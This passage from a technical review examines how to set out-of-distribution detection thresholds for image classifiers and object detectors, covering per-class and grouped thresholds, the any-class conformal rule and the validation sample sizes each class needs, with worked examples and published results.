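1. It takes the network's features inside the box and computes the negative distance to the nearest class mean.
2. It subtracts the part of this score that the area of the box predicts, using a straight line fitted within each group.
3. It computes the p-value of the result against reference boxes from the same group only.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) and driving scenes (BDD100K). The table gives their results for a 5% target with progressively finer reference groups. AUROC is the probability that a random ID box scores higher than a random OOD box, so 50% means no separation and 100% means perfect separation.

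| Reference boxes | PASCAL-VOC: false alarm rates across groups | PASCAL-VOC: AUROC | BDD100K: false alarm rates across groups | BDD100K: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.05–20.1% | 74.2% | 0.0–36.6% | 94.4% |
| Grouped by size | 2.5–6.3% | 91.8% | 3.4–36.2% | 96.2% |
| Grouped by size and border contact | 0.8–7.4% | 91.8% | 2.6–5.3% | 95.9% |
| The same, with the area trend removed | 0.8–7.5% | 93.0% | 2.6–5.8% | 96.3% |

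On BDD100K, grouping by size alone still left one of the eight groups with a false alarm rate of 36.2%. Boxes at the border were a small part of their size level, so their many false alarms hardly changed its average. A threshold per group equalises the rates between groups, but a group's rate can still hide differences within the group, just as the overall rate can hide differences between groups.

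Unlike the per-class rates of Guarrera and colleagues, these rates come from images that were not used to set the thresholds, and they vary as expected. The highest rate on PASCAL-VOC, 7.5%, is for a group with 362 reference boxes and 544 test boxes. For groups of this size, chance alone produces a rate between 2.4% and 8.1% in 95% of cases.

One weakness is that the reference boxes come from the object detector's training images. In Balachandran's tests, a similar shortcut nearly doubled the false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues checked for this with two object detectors, both data sets and targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, which gave 93 combinations of group and target. By chance, about five of the 93 false alarm rates would fall outside their expected ranges, above or below. None was above its range, but 23 were below. The references were therefore not quite exchangeable with new boxes, but the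 error led to too few false alarms.

They also prove a bound that does not require exchangeability. The false alarm rate in a group is at most α + δ, where δ measures how much more often new ID boxes get low scores than the reference boxes do. With a single reference distribution, δ reached 49 percentage points in the worst group. With PLUM, it was at most 5.2 points for target rates up to 10%.

Grouping accounts for only part of the high AUROC. PLUM takes its features from the last general-purpose layer of the network, before the layers that serve only the known classes. On PASCAL-VOC, this change of layer alone added 15.7 points of AUROC, grouping alone added 6.5, and the two together added 34.5. Some of the separation also comes from differences between the image collections. When Lee and colleagues applied the score to boxes that contained no object, it still separated PASCAL-VOC from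 one of the OOD collections with an AUROC of 73.5%.

### When grouping finds more outliers, and when it misses more

Sorting boxes into groups does not change the order of the scores within any group. The improvement from 74.2% to 91.8% therefore has to come from comparisons between boxes of different groups. Lee and colleagues explain this with an example in which half of all boxes are small and half are large, both among ID and among OOD boxes. Every score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are:

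| | Small boxes | Large boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **ID** | −10 | 0 |
| **OOD** | −12 | −2 |

Within each size, an ID box outscores an OOD box 92.1% of the time. When the sizes differ, the larger box always scores higher, and the ID box outscores the OOD box in half of these pairs. Such pairs make up half of the total, so the AUROC for all boxes together is only 71.1%. Ranking each box against others of its own size removes the mixed-size pairs and restores the AUROC to 92.1%. In the real PASCAL-VOC data, about 83% of all pairs compared boxes from different groups.

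The thresholds show the same effect. A single threshold of −11.28 accepts 95% of ID boxes overall, but rejects 10% of the small ones and none of the large ones. It misses 61.8% of the OOD boxes, including 24% of the small ones and almost all of the large ones. Separate thresholds of −11.64 for small boxes and −1.64 for large boxes reject 5% of the ID boxes and miss 36.1% of the OOD boxes of each size.

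Grouping made detection worse for small boxes, from 24% missed to 36%, and the overall result improved only because half of the OOD boxes were large. If more than about 84% of them had been small, the single threshold would have missed fewer. In general, the missed detection rate is also a weighted average:

M = Σ_j q_j M_j(t_j)

Here q_j is the share of OOD inputs that fall into group j, and M_j(t_j) is the share of those that the threshold t_j accepts. The weights q_j need not match the proportions of the groups among ID inputs. Per-group thresholds are lower than a single threshold in groups with low ID scores and higher in groups with high ID scores. They therefore tend to miss more outliers than a single threshold does when most outliers fall into groups with low ID scores.

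Lee and colleagues observed this with a second object detector, Deformable DETR, on BDD100K. Only 2.7% of the ID boxes touched the border of the image, compared with about a third of the OOD boxes. Boxes at the border had low scores whether they were ID or OOD. With a single reference distribution and a 5% target, the false alarm rate was 16.8% for ID boxes at the border and 4.6% for the others, or 4.9% overall. The single distribution raised too many false alarms for ID boxes at the border, but it helped detection because touching the border was itself a sign of being OOD. With PLUM, border contact no longer counted as evidence, and the AUROC fell from 95.8% to 94.4%.

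The same mechanism could explain why separate thresholds missed more OOD images on ImageNet. If the classifier tends to assign OOD images to classes with low ID scores, the lower thresholds for those classes would let more OOD images through. This is a guess, because Guarrera and colleagues do not report which labels the OOD images received on ImageNet. The overall acceptance rate does not explain the extra misses, since the per-class scheme accepted less than 95% of ID images in every class and so rejected slightly more ID images overall.

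Outliers sometimes concentrate in a few predicted classes. Guarrera and colleagues found that their CIFAR-100 classifier gave most of the SVHN house numbers the same label. They take this as a reason for per-class thresholds, but these help only if the threshold for that label is higher than the single threshold would be. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* reports that most of the misclassified blazars, quasars and novae fell in the "CV" class. With a 2.5% target, the detector caught all the rare objects in every other predicted class, but only 91.9% of those predicted as CV.

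### Two comparisons from biology

Graf and colleagues tested predicted-class thresholds on their liver images with two kinds of OOD tissue, dying cells and processing artefacts. With a distance-based score, separate thresholds reduced the share of known-lesion pixels that the detector rejected from 28.1% to 3.6%, but raised the share of OOD pixels that it accepted as a known lesion from 0.7% to 10.5%. Graf and colleagues prefer the result with separate thresholds because known lesions are likely to be more common than unknown ones. They are most concerned about abnormal tissue that the system labels healthy, and the rate of this error hardly changed, at 0.20% with one threshold and 0.16% with separate ones.

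However, the two schemes had different acceptance targets, which Graf and colleagues chose on validation data: 98.6% for the single threshold and 99.6% for the separate ones. A higher target by itself rejects fewer known lesions and accepts more OOD tissue, so the figures do not isolate the effect of grouping. For the maximum logit, both schemes had a target of 99.8%, and the trade-off was reversed. Separate thresholds rejected slightly more known-lesion pixels (2.8% instead of 2.1%) and missed fewer OOD pixels (40.7% instead of 46.6%).

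Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for each class on two collections of plankton images. They measured an F-score that combines correct labelling of known species with rejection of unknown ones. Averaged over five combinations of network and method, separate thresholds raised the F-score from 94.4% to 94.8% on animal plankton and lowered it from 93.1% to 92.8% on plant plankton. Kareinen and colleagues do not consider the difference significant and recommend a single threshold when examples of unknown classes are available for tuning it.

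Both schemes in their experiment used such examples. The single threshold was a fixed score, chosen for the best average result over five rounds with different species held out as unknown. The separate thresholds were all set at one fixed quantile, chosen the same way. On the plant plankton, accuracy on known species varied less between rounds with the quantile thresholds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points instead of 1.0 to 2.2. Part of this steadiness probably comes from using a quantile at all, since each round trained a new network and the same score may not be equivalent in two networks. A single threshold set by a quantile would share that advantage, but Kareinen and colleagues did not test one.

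## Does a threshold per predicted class protect each true class?

Predicted-class thresholds limit false alarms among the images that a classifier labels as cats, but a user may care more about the images that show cats. The two groups differ whenever the classifier makes mistakes involving cats, and a detector can accept 95% of the images labeled as cats while accepting much less of the images that show them.

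### Two meanings of "95% within each class"

Write Y for the true class of an ID input and Ŷ for the class that the classifier predicts. "The detector accepts 95% within each class" can mean either of these, with α = 0.05:

- by predicted class: P(accept | Ŷ = j) ≥ 1 − α for every class j
- by true class: P(accept | Y = c) ≥ 1 − α for every class c

Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs. It calls 900 of the cats "cat" and 100 "dog", and it calls 980 of the dogs "dog" and 20 "cat". Predicted-class thresholds then reject 5% of each predicted group. In this invented example, the rejections fall as follows:

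| | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cats** | 36 of 900 rejected | 50 of 100 rejected | 86 of 1,000 (8.6%) |
| **Dogs** | 10 of 20 rejected | 4 of 980 rejected | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) |
| **Total** | 46 of 920 (5%) | 54 of 1,080 (5%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |

Both columns meet the target exactly, but the detector rejects cats six times as often as dogs. It rejects half of the misclassified cats and half of the misclassified dogs, and the classifier mislabels cats five times as often as dogs.

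A rare class can be rejected much more often, just as it can under a single threshold. If the classifier also has a wolf class but labels nearly all wolves "dog", and these wolves make up 4% of the images with that label, the threshold for "dog" could reject all of the wolves.

The example assumes that misclassified images get low scores, and experiments support this. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the maximum softmax probability tends to be lower for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) compared several detectors on CIFAR-10 and four OOD sets. Every detector was much better at distinguishing OOD images from correctly classified ID images than from misclassified ones. A misclassified image often looks like two classes at once, or like a poor example of its own class, and many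 scores are low for such images, as they are for unknown objects.

With a perfect classifier, the predicted groups are the true classes, so the two meanings coincide. Guarrera and colleagues argue for predicted-class thresholds by considering an input that the classifier labels correctly. The acceptance rates they plot are for each "activated logit", meaning each predicted class. These rates, 94.9% to 95.0%, therefore don't measure how often the detector rejected images of each true class.

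### Testing the input against every class

A threshold for the true class would be easy to compute from labelled validation data, but nobody knows which class's threshold to look up for a new input. The any-class rule gets around this by trying all of them:

1. For each class c, choose a score s_c(x) that measures how well x fits that class. It could be the logit for c, or the negative distance to the mean of c.
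2. Collect the n_c validation examples whose true class is c, whatever the classifier called them, and compute s_c for each.
3. For a new input x, compute a p-value for every class: p_c(x) = (1 + number of these examples with a score ≤ s_c(x)) / (n_c + 1).
4. Reject x only if p_c(x) ≤ α for every class c.

Suppose each class has 99 validation images, and the classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog". Only 2 of the 99 dogs have a "dog" logit no higher than the photograph's, so its p-value for that class is 3/100. For "cat", 11 of the 99 cats have a logit no higher than the photograph's, which gives a p-value of 12/100. With α = 5%, a detector that tested only the predicted class would reject the photograph, but the any-class rule accepts it because its p-value for "cat" is above 5%.

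The proof is short. Take a new input X of true class c that is exchangeable with the validation examples of that class. The rank argument for a single threshold applies within the class, so:

P(p_c(X) ≤ α | Y = c) ≤ α

The rule rejects X only if all the p-values are at most α, and p_c(X) is one of them. Therefore:

P(reject | Y = c) ≤ P(p_c(X) ≤ α | Y = c) ≤ α

The argument works for every class c, so the detector accepts inputs from each true class at least 1 − α of the time, on average over validation sets. The proof doesn't use the classifier's accuracy or the scores for the other classes. A designer can choose a different α for each class. Vovk gives the example of a spam filter, where losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting spam through.

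The rule leaves the classifier's label unchanged, so in the example the system accepts the photograph of a cat and calls it a dog. Whether that is better than rejecting it depends on what rejection is for. If rejections are meant to alert a biologist to a possible new species, an ordinary cat should not trigger one. If the system rejects doubtful images so that a human can label them, rejecting the photograph would have been useful.

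### From prediction sets to rejections

The any-class rule comes from conformal prediction, where the set of labels contains every class that the data do not rule out:

C(x) = {c : p_c(x) > α}

The any-class rule rejects x exactly when this set is empty.

Vovk proved a general version of the guarantee, in which each example belongs to a category and the p-value compares it only with validation examples of the same category. The category may depend on the label and on a model fitted to separate training data. The guarantee holds for each true class if the category is the label, and for each predicted class if the category is the classifier's prediction, but neither choice gives both guarantees.

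A detector can protect both true and predicted classes by using pairs of the two as categories. For an image that the classifier calls a dog, the detector would compare it separately with dogs that the classifier called dogs and with cats that it called dogs. This limits the false alarm rate to α in every inner cell of the table above, and so in every row and column. The difficulty is that ten classes make 100 pairs, and a good classifier leaves most of the off-diagonal cells almost empty.

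Dividing the data ever more finely cannot give a useful guarantee for each individual input. Vovk shows that, when every individual input has probability zero, a method with such a guarantee must include each label with probability at least 1 − α for almost every input, so it would hardly ever reject anything.

Much of the work on conformal prediction treats an empty set as a nuisance because it cannot contain the true label. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, call empty sets "non-actionable" and describe a change that always includes the most likely label. The change loses little in their method, where empty sets arise only from a random number used in the construction. But if a detector rejects inputs whose sets are empty, the same change would stop it from rejecting any input.

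In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) interpret an empty prediction set as "I don't know". For each class, they estimate the density of its training examples in the network's feature space and use the density at x as the score for that class. The threshold for a class is a low quantile of the densities at held-out examples of the same class. Each class has its own estimate and threshold, so a designer can add or remove a class without retraining the others.

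Hechtlinger and colleagues state the guarantee for every sample size but use the plain quantile. The guarantee requires the corrected quantile, which is built into the p-values above.

They also explain why the softmax probability of class c is a poor choice for s_c. Because softmax probabilities sum to one, they are all low only when an image could plausibly belong to many classes, and then the set should contain many labels rather than none. An image unlike anything in the training data may get a probability near one for some class and easily pass that class's threshold. The guarantee for ID inputs holds with either score, but an empty set is a sign of an unfamiliar input only if the score measures resemblance to a class.

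Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, also require the set to contain the true label for at least 1 − α of the inputs from each known class. They treat inputs with an empty set as outliers. They argue that a density estimated separately for each class ignores what distinguishes the classes, so they use a learned score instead. In one of their constructed examples, two classes are well separated along one of ten dimensions and identical along the others, and a large share of the inputs get both labels even when the true densities are used.

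### What the any-class rule costs

An OOD input has to pass only one of the K class tests. If each test passed a share b of OOD inputs, independently of the others, the missed detection rate would be:

1 − (1 − b)^K

With b = 1%, this is 9.6% for 10 classes, 63% for 100 classes and almost 100% for 1,000 classes. Real tests are not independent, because an image that resembles a wolf usually resembles a dog too. In general, the missed detection rate is at least the largest of the individual pass rates and at most their sum.

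ID inputs have the same extra chances. A cat image that fails the test for cats is still accepted if it passes the test for dogs, so the acceptance rate can be well above the target. On ImageNet, with a target of 50% for each class, Hechtlinger and colleagues found that the sets contained 2.7 labels on average and only 25.2% were empty. The any-class rule would therefore have accepted about 75% of the images. Some of their examples, at a target of 30%, failed the test for their own class but passed the test for another. The set for a photograph of a cradle contains only "sleeping bag", and the set for a photograph of a mountain contains only "ski".

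The gap was much smaller with only two classes. On celebrity portraits labelled male or female, the share of empty sets was roughly α. A conventional network trained on the same portraits was 96.3% accurate, which suggests the two classes were easy to separate. Few portraits failed the test for their own class and passed the test for the other.

Acceptance above the target satisfies the guarantee, but it can let through outliers that a stricter threshold would reject. With α = 1%, Hechtlinger and colleagues' ImageNet detector rejected all 100 images of random noise, which are an easy case. It also rejected all eleven Jackson Pollock paintings, but at α = 50%. A photograph of a boxing match, which has no ImageNet class, was rejected only once α reached 55%. At α = 50%, the guarantee allows the detector to reject half of all genuine inputs, which is too many for practical use.

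Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025) point out in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* that a class with fewer than 1/α − 1 validation examples stays in every prediction set. With α = 5%, a single class with 18 examples therefore makes the any-class rule accept every input, including noise. With predicted-class thresholds, a group that is too small disables rejection only for inputs with that predicted label.

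Fermanian and colleagues study plant photographs submitted by the public, in which many species have few examples. Leaving such classes out of the tests restores the detector's ability to reject but removes the guarantee for those classes. Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest that omitting small classes can preserve the overall rate, which is a weaker guarantee than one for each class.

### Predicted by the network, calibrated on the true class

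In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) define two tests for image classifiers. One checks whether the image could come from any of the training classes, and rejects if the largest class p-value is at most α. This is the any-class rule, and they prove its guarantee in the same way as above.

The other checks whether the image could come from the class that the network predicts. Unlike Guarrera and colleagues, Haroush and colleagues compare an image called "dog" with validation images that really show dogs, whatever the network called them. In the cat and dog example, their threshold for "dog" would come from the 1,000 dogs, including the 20 that the network called cats. The detector would then apply it to the 1,080 images called "dog", including 100 cats. Because the threshold is set on one group and applied to a different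 one, the rank argument gives no guarantee for either the predicted or the true class.

Haroush and colleagues recognise that misclassification spoils the test, and bound the false alarm rate using the accuracy of the classifier:

P(reject) ≤ α · P(Ŷ = Y) + P(Ŷ ≠ Y)

The second term allows for the possibility that the detector rejects every misclassified image. The first term assumes that it rejects at most a share α of the correctly classified ones, and this does not follow. The p-values are valid for all images of a class taken together, and the correctly classified images are a selection from these. If the images that fail the test for their own class all happened to be correctly classified, the first term would have to be α itself. A bound that always holds is:

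P(reject) ≤ α + P(Ŷ ≠ Y)

The two formulas give similar limits, 14.5% and 15%, for the cats in the example, 10% of which the classifier mislabels. The original bound will usually hold in practice, because correctly classified images tend to score higher than others. With either formula, the limit is about three times the intended 5% for cats and about 7% for dogs.

The detector that Haroush and colleagues propose uses the predicted-class test. In their main benchmark, they set its threshold to reject 5% of all ID images and compare how many OOD images it catches. They do not use the adjustment for accuracy in this benchmark.

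### One threshold, lenient enough for the worst class

Another way to protect every true class is to keep a single score s(x), such as the maximum logit, and lower its threshold until even the worst class reaches the target:

1. For each class c, compute the corrected quantile t_c from the scores of the validation examples that truly belong to c.
2. Use the lowest of these values, t = min_c t_c, for every input.

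An input of class c scores below t_c with probability at most α. Since the lowest threshold, t, is no higher than t_c, the detector rejects the input with probability at most α. This is a special case of the any-class rule, because when all classes share one score, passing at least one class test is the same as reaching the lowest threshold.

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, study the general problem in which labelled data come from several known sources, such as hospitals, but the source of a new case is unknown. They take the largest p-value over the sources, which produces the union of the prediction sets from each source. This union is valid for every source, but a source whose data are more spread out can make the sets large for all the others.

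The same happens with thresholds. In the earlier example with small and large boxes, separate thresholds missed 36% of the OOD boxes of each size. A single threshold lenient enough for the small boxes would miss 36% of the small OOD boxes and almost all of the large ones, or 68% overall if half of the OOD boxes are large.

Class-specific scores can avoid some of this. Suppose that cats and trucks are far apart, with 95% of cats within a distance of 3 from their class mean and 95% of trucks within 1 of theirs. If each class's score is the distance to its own mean, the any-class rule accepts inputs within 3 of the cat mean or within 1 of the truck mean. If the shared score is the distance to the nearest mean, the worst-class threshold accepts everything within 3 of either mean. It therefore accepts an unfamiliar vehicle at a distance of 2 from the truck mean, which the any-class rule rejects.

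However, Yang and Jin show that, with enough data, one suitably chosen score shared by all sources gives the smallest label sets that are valid for every source. At least one source then has almost exactly the target coverage. They minimise the size of the label sets and do not consider OOD inputs, so the result does not identify the best score for a detector. It does suggest that making scores comparable between classes before taking the minimum is important.

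Sampling noise also lowers the worst-class threshold, because the lowest class threshold tends to be one that was estimated too low by chance. Suppose 100 classes have identical score distributions and 99 validation examples each. With α = 5%, any one of the class thresholds would give an average false alarm rate of 5%, but the lowest of the 100 typically gives about 1.2%. The detector then misses more OOD inputs than necessary.

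The two approaches can be combined if there are enough labelled data for two validation sets. The first set is used to compute the class p-values, and the largest p-value for an input becomes its shared score. The second set is used to set a worst-class threshold for this score. The guarantee for each true class still holds, and the second step can remove some of the excess acceptance that the any-class rule produces on its own.

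### Calibrating on correctly classified examples only

A designer could also discard the misclassified validation examples and set each threshold on the rest. Among correctly classified inputs, the true and predicted classes are the same, so the choice between the two meanings disappears. The rank argument then gives:

P(reject | Y = c and Ŷ = c) ≤ α

This does not cover the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which are the ones the detector is most likely to reject. In the example, the thresholds would now reject 45 of the 900 correctly classified cats and 49 of the 980 correctly classified dogs, up from 36 and 4. Both thresholds have therefore risen, so they must still reject at least the 50 of 100 misclassified cats and 10 of 20 misclassified dogs that they rejected before. In total, the detector would reject between 9.5% and 14.5% of the cats and between 5.9% and 6.9% of the dogs.

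The upper limits match the formula of Haroush and colleagues, which holds for this version of the calibration. For a class that the classifier recognises only 60% of the time, the formula gives an upper limit of 43% on the false alarm rate.

Some researchers would not count all of these rejections as errors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes a detector's purpose as filtering out inputs the model cannot predict properly. On this view, rejecting a cat that the classifier would misclassify as a dog is a success. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) goes further and uses misclassified validation images in place of OOD images to choose a threshold. In all its tests, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect classifications was higher than the best threshold for real OOD images,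 so it tended to reject too many images.

That is a reasonable goal for a system that passes doubtful cases to a human. But "95% accepted" then applies only to inputs that the classifier gets right, which an operator cannot identify without the true labels. In the example, an operator who planned for 5% false alarms among all ID inputs would get between 7.7% and 10.7%.

For K classes and a target false alarm rate α, the options compare as follows:

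| Rule | Average guarantee for ID inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold by predicted class | At most α rejected within each predicted class | Can reject far more than α of a true class that the classifier often mislabels |
| Any-class rule | At most α rejected within each true class | OOD inputs get K chances to pass, and one very small class disables all rejection |
| Single threshold for the worst class | At most α rejected within each true class | Too lenient for classes with high scores, and sensitive to noise in the lowest estimate |
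| Threshold by predicted class, set on correctly classified examples | At most α rejected among the correctly classified inputs of each class | No limit on rejections of misclassified inputs |

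## How many validation examples does each class need?

A per-class threshold uses only one class's validation scores, so it is noisier than a threshold set on all of them. For a 5% target, a class with fewer than 19 validation examples gets no threshold under the average guarantee. A high-confidence guarantee that holds for 1,000 classes at once requires at least 194 examples per class.

The validation images that count as examples of a class depend on the rule. For predicted-class thresholds, they are the images that the classifier assigns to the class, so a class it rarely predicts can have too few examples even if many images truly belong to it. For the any-class rule, they are the images that truly belong to the class, and the false alarm rates below are upper limits.

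The ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has about five validation images per class, far below the minimum of 19. The plain quantile would still give each class a threshold, but that threshold would be the lowest of five scores and would reject one in six new ID images on average (16.7%).

### A thousand classes with 50 examples each

Suppose a designer has 50 validation images for each of 1,000 classes and sets α = 5%. Then α(n + 1) is 2.55, which is rounded down to k = 2 for the corrected quantile, so each threshold is the second-lowest score in its class. By the Beta law for a single threshold, each class's realised false alarm rate follows Beta(2, 49), with a mean of 3.9% and a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

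The mean is below 5% because of rounding. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that average rates are multiples of 1/(n + 1). With n = 50, the rule gives 2/51 (3.9%) because 3/51 (5.9%) would exceed 5%.

The rate of a given class exceeds 10% if at most one of its 50 validation scores came from the lowest-scoring tenth of the class:

P(Binomial(50, 0.1) ≤ 1) = 0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 3.4%

About 34 of the 1,000 classes will therefore have more than twice the intended false alarm rate, and the worst class will typically have a rate of about 18%. These failures come from chance alone, so the designer cannot predict which classes they will affect.

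| Validation examples per class | k | Realised false alarm rate: mean (standard deviation) | Expected number of classes above 10%, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5.0% (4.8 points) | 135 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9% (2.7 points) | 34 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% (2.1 points) | 24 |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% (1.5 points) | 3.5 |

Doubling the examples from 50 to 100 helps less than one might expect, because the finer grid also lets the mean rise to 5%.

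If all 50,000 scores set a single threshold instead, k is 2,500 and the standard deviation of the overall false alarm rate is only 0.1 points. Separate thresholds treat classes more evenly only if the sampling noise they add is smaller than the real differences between classes. The ImageNet results of Guarrera and colleagues imply a real spread between classes of about 3.7 points under a single threshold, after subtracting measurement noise. Separate thresholds with 50 examples per class would reduce that spread only to 2.7 points.

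### A guarantee for every class at once

The high-confidence guarantee for one class allows a probability δ that its threshold is too high. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calibrates several groups separately in this way and leaves δ unchanged, because it does not claim that all the guarantees hold at the same time. With 1,000 classes, 59 examples in each and a 5% target, nearly 50 classes would exceed the target.

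To cover all K classes at once, let each class fail with probability at most δ/K. The probability that at least one class fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is δ. Using the lowest validation score in each class as its threshold, the requirement becomes:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ/K, or n ≥ ln(δ/K) / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% target and 95% confidence, this gives 104 examples per class for 10 classes, 149 for 100 classes and 194 for 1,000 classes. Every tenfold increase in the number of classes adds about 45 examples per class. The total grows much faster, reaching 194,000 images for 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has about 100 validation images per class, slightly fewer than the 104 required, so it supports 94% confidence.

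The sum of the failure probabilities bounds the chance of at least one failure, even if the failures are related. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the same bound to choose among 315 candidate rules for accepting a classifier's labels. To certify an error rate of at most 5% among the accepted images, it needs at least 171 accepted validation images with no errors.

If the classes' validation scores are independent, a designer can multiply the separate confidence levels instead of dividing δ among the classes. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) does this for two classes. For 1,000 classes, multiplying lowers the minimum only from 194 to 193 examples per class, so dividing δ is nearly as efficient.

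The larger drawback is that the thresholds are lenient, so they let through more out-of-distribution inputs. With 194 examples and the lowest score as the threshold, the average false alarm rate is 1/195, or 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% the designer would tolerate. With 50 examples per class, the lowest limit on the false alarm rate that all 1,000 classes can meet with 95% confidence is 18%.

### Why class averages hide the failures

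In the example with 50 images per class, the false alarm rate averages 3.9% over the 1,000 classes. This is below the 5% target, even though 34 classes have rates above 10%, so a table that reported only the average would hide those classes. Classes with too few images to set a threshold lower the average further, since their false alarm rate is zero.

Most research on small classes concerns prediction sets, where the *coverage* of a class is the share of its inputs whose set contains the true label. An input whose set contains its true label has passed the test for its own class, so under the any-class rule, 90% coverage means a false alarm rate of at most 10%. The results carry over to OOD detectors only through the quantile step that both methods share. Researchers also report the average set size, but it does not measure how many OOD inputs get an empty set. A class without a threshold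 adds its label to every prediction set, which may be tolerable, but it also stops the any-class rule from rejecting any input.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, set a single threshold on ImageNet for 90% coverage and measured 89.8% overall. Coverage was 99.2% for flamingos but 50.8% for water jugs. Their main measure is the average gap between each class's coverage and the target. An average gap of 3 percentage points could mean that every class is off by 3 points, or that 940 of 1,000 classes are exactly on target and the other 60 have 40% coverage.

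Counting the classes that fail badly is more informative, but it requires many test images. If the true rate of false alarms were exactly 5% in all 1,000 classes, and each class had 50 test images, about 38 classes would still have a measured rate above 10% by chance. In comparisons between methods on ImageNet, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (*Predicted Class Correction*, 2026) could not demonstrate an improvement in the worst class's coverage with fewer than about 35 test images per class, even for thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test labels.

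### Wider targets, merged classes and pooled thresholds

The simplest remedy is to accept a higher false alarm rate for rare classes, so that each still has its own guarantee, though a weaker one. For a guarantee that holds on average, the lowest target rate that n examples support is 1/(n + 1), which is 10% for nine examples. For a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence, the lowest target rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 14% for 20 examples.

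Randomising the threshold can keep the false alarm rate at the original target on average. For a class with ten examples, the detector could use the lowest score as the threshold with probability 55% and accept everything otherwise, which gives an average rate of exactly 5%. Ding and colleagues tested randomisation on prediction sets. Randomisation made separate thresholds more accurate, but the sets remained too large to be useful, and two identical inputs could get different answers.

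A designer can also merge rare classes and set one threshold for the group. Five classes with ten examples each give 50 examples in total, which is enough to set a threshold with an average false alarm rate of 3.9%. The guarantee then applies only to the group as a whole. If one class supplies a fifth of the group's inputs and all of its false alarms, that class has a false alarm rate of almost 20%. The designer must choose the groups without looking at the scores used to set the threshold.

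Another option is to give rare classes the pooled threshold, set on all validation scores together. This has a less obvious cost. Let w be the share of ID inputs that belong to these classes. The pooled threshold rejects at most a share α of all inputs, and in the worst case every one of those rejections falls on the rare classes. The other classes, with their own thresholds, add at most α(1 − w). The overall limit is therefore:

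α + α(1 − w) = α(2 − w)

With α = 5% and w = 10%, up to 9.5% of all ID inputs and half of the inputs from rare classes could be wrongly flagged as OOD. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) avoids this by setting a shared threshold for the rare classes, using a quantile of only their combined scores. This keeps the false alarm rate within α for the rare classes as a group, and so for all ID inputs together, provided the rare classes have enough examples between them.

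### Clustering classes with similar scores

Merging does no harm if the merged classes have the same score distribution, because the same threshold then suits all of them. Ding and colleagues built their 2023 method on this. With the sign of the scores reversed to match the convention here, it works as follows:

1. Split the validation data at random into two parts, one for forming clusters and one for setting thresholds.
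2. In the first part, describe each class by several quantiles of its scores: the 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% quantiles, and the α quantile.
3. Set aside the classes with too few examples to compute these quantiles.
4. Group the remaining classes with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points in the same cluster. Classes with more examples get more weight.
5. In the second part, compute one corrected quantile for each cluster. Classes set aside in step 3 use the pooled threshold.

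The split matters because the clusters must not depend on the scores that set the thresholds. With 50 examples per class on ImageNet, Ding and colleagues used about nine tenths of the data to form between 7 and 12 clusters.

The method guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α, on average, for the inputs in each cluster. For a single class, the limit is α + ε, where ε is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the fractions of two classes' inputs that score below it, for any two classes in the cluster. If all classes in the cluster have the same score distribution, ε is zero and the limit for each class is α. In practice ε is unknown, and with a 5% target, an ε of five percentage points doubles the limit to 10%.

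Ding and colleagues tested the method with a 90% coverage target on ImageNet, CIFAR-100, the scene photographs of Places365, and iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs. For iNaturalist, they used families of species as classes and kept only those with enough images, which left more than 600. The table gives the average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points, for scores based on the softmax probability.

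| Average examples per class | ImageNet: one threshold | ImageNet: one per class | ImageNet: clustered | iNaturalist: one threshold | iNaturalist: one per class | iNaturalist: clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

Clustering helped most with about 20 examples per class. With 20 examples, the distances on CIFAR-100 and Places365 were 3.6 and 3.9 points for clustering, 4.0 and 4.5 for a single threshold, and 5.6 and 5.4 for separate thresholds.

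Nearly all the error of per-class thresholds is sampling noise. With 50 validation examples per class and a 10% false alarm target, the Beta distribution predicts that a class's false alarm rate will miss the target by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and the measured average on ImageNet was 3.4. More examples therefore steadily reduce this error, while the error of a single threshold shared by all classes stays the same.

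Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than 10 examples, clustering classes when most have about 20 to 75, and a separate threshold for each class when even the rarest has about 100. They based this advice on a 90% target. For 95% acceptance, these numbers are probably higher, because the minimum number of examples needed to set any threshold rises from 9 to 19.

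### Shrinking class thresholds toward the pooled one

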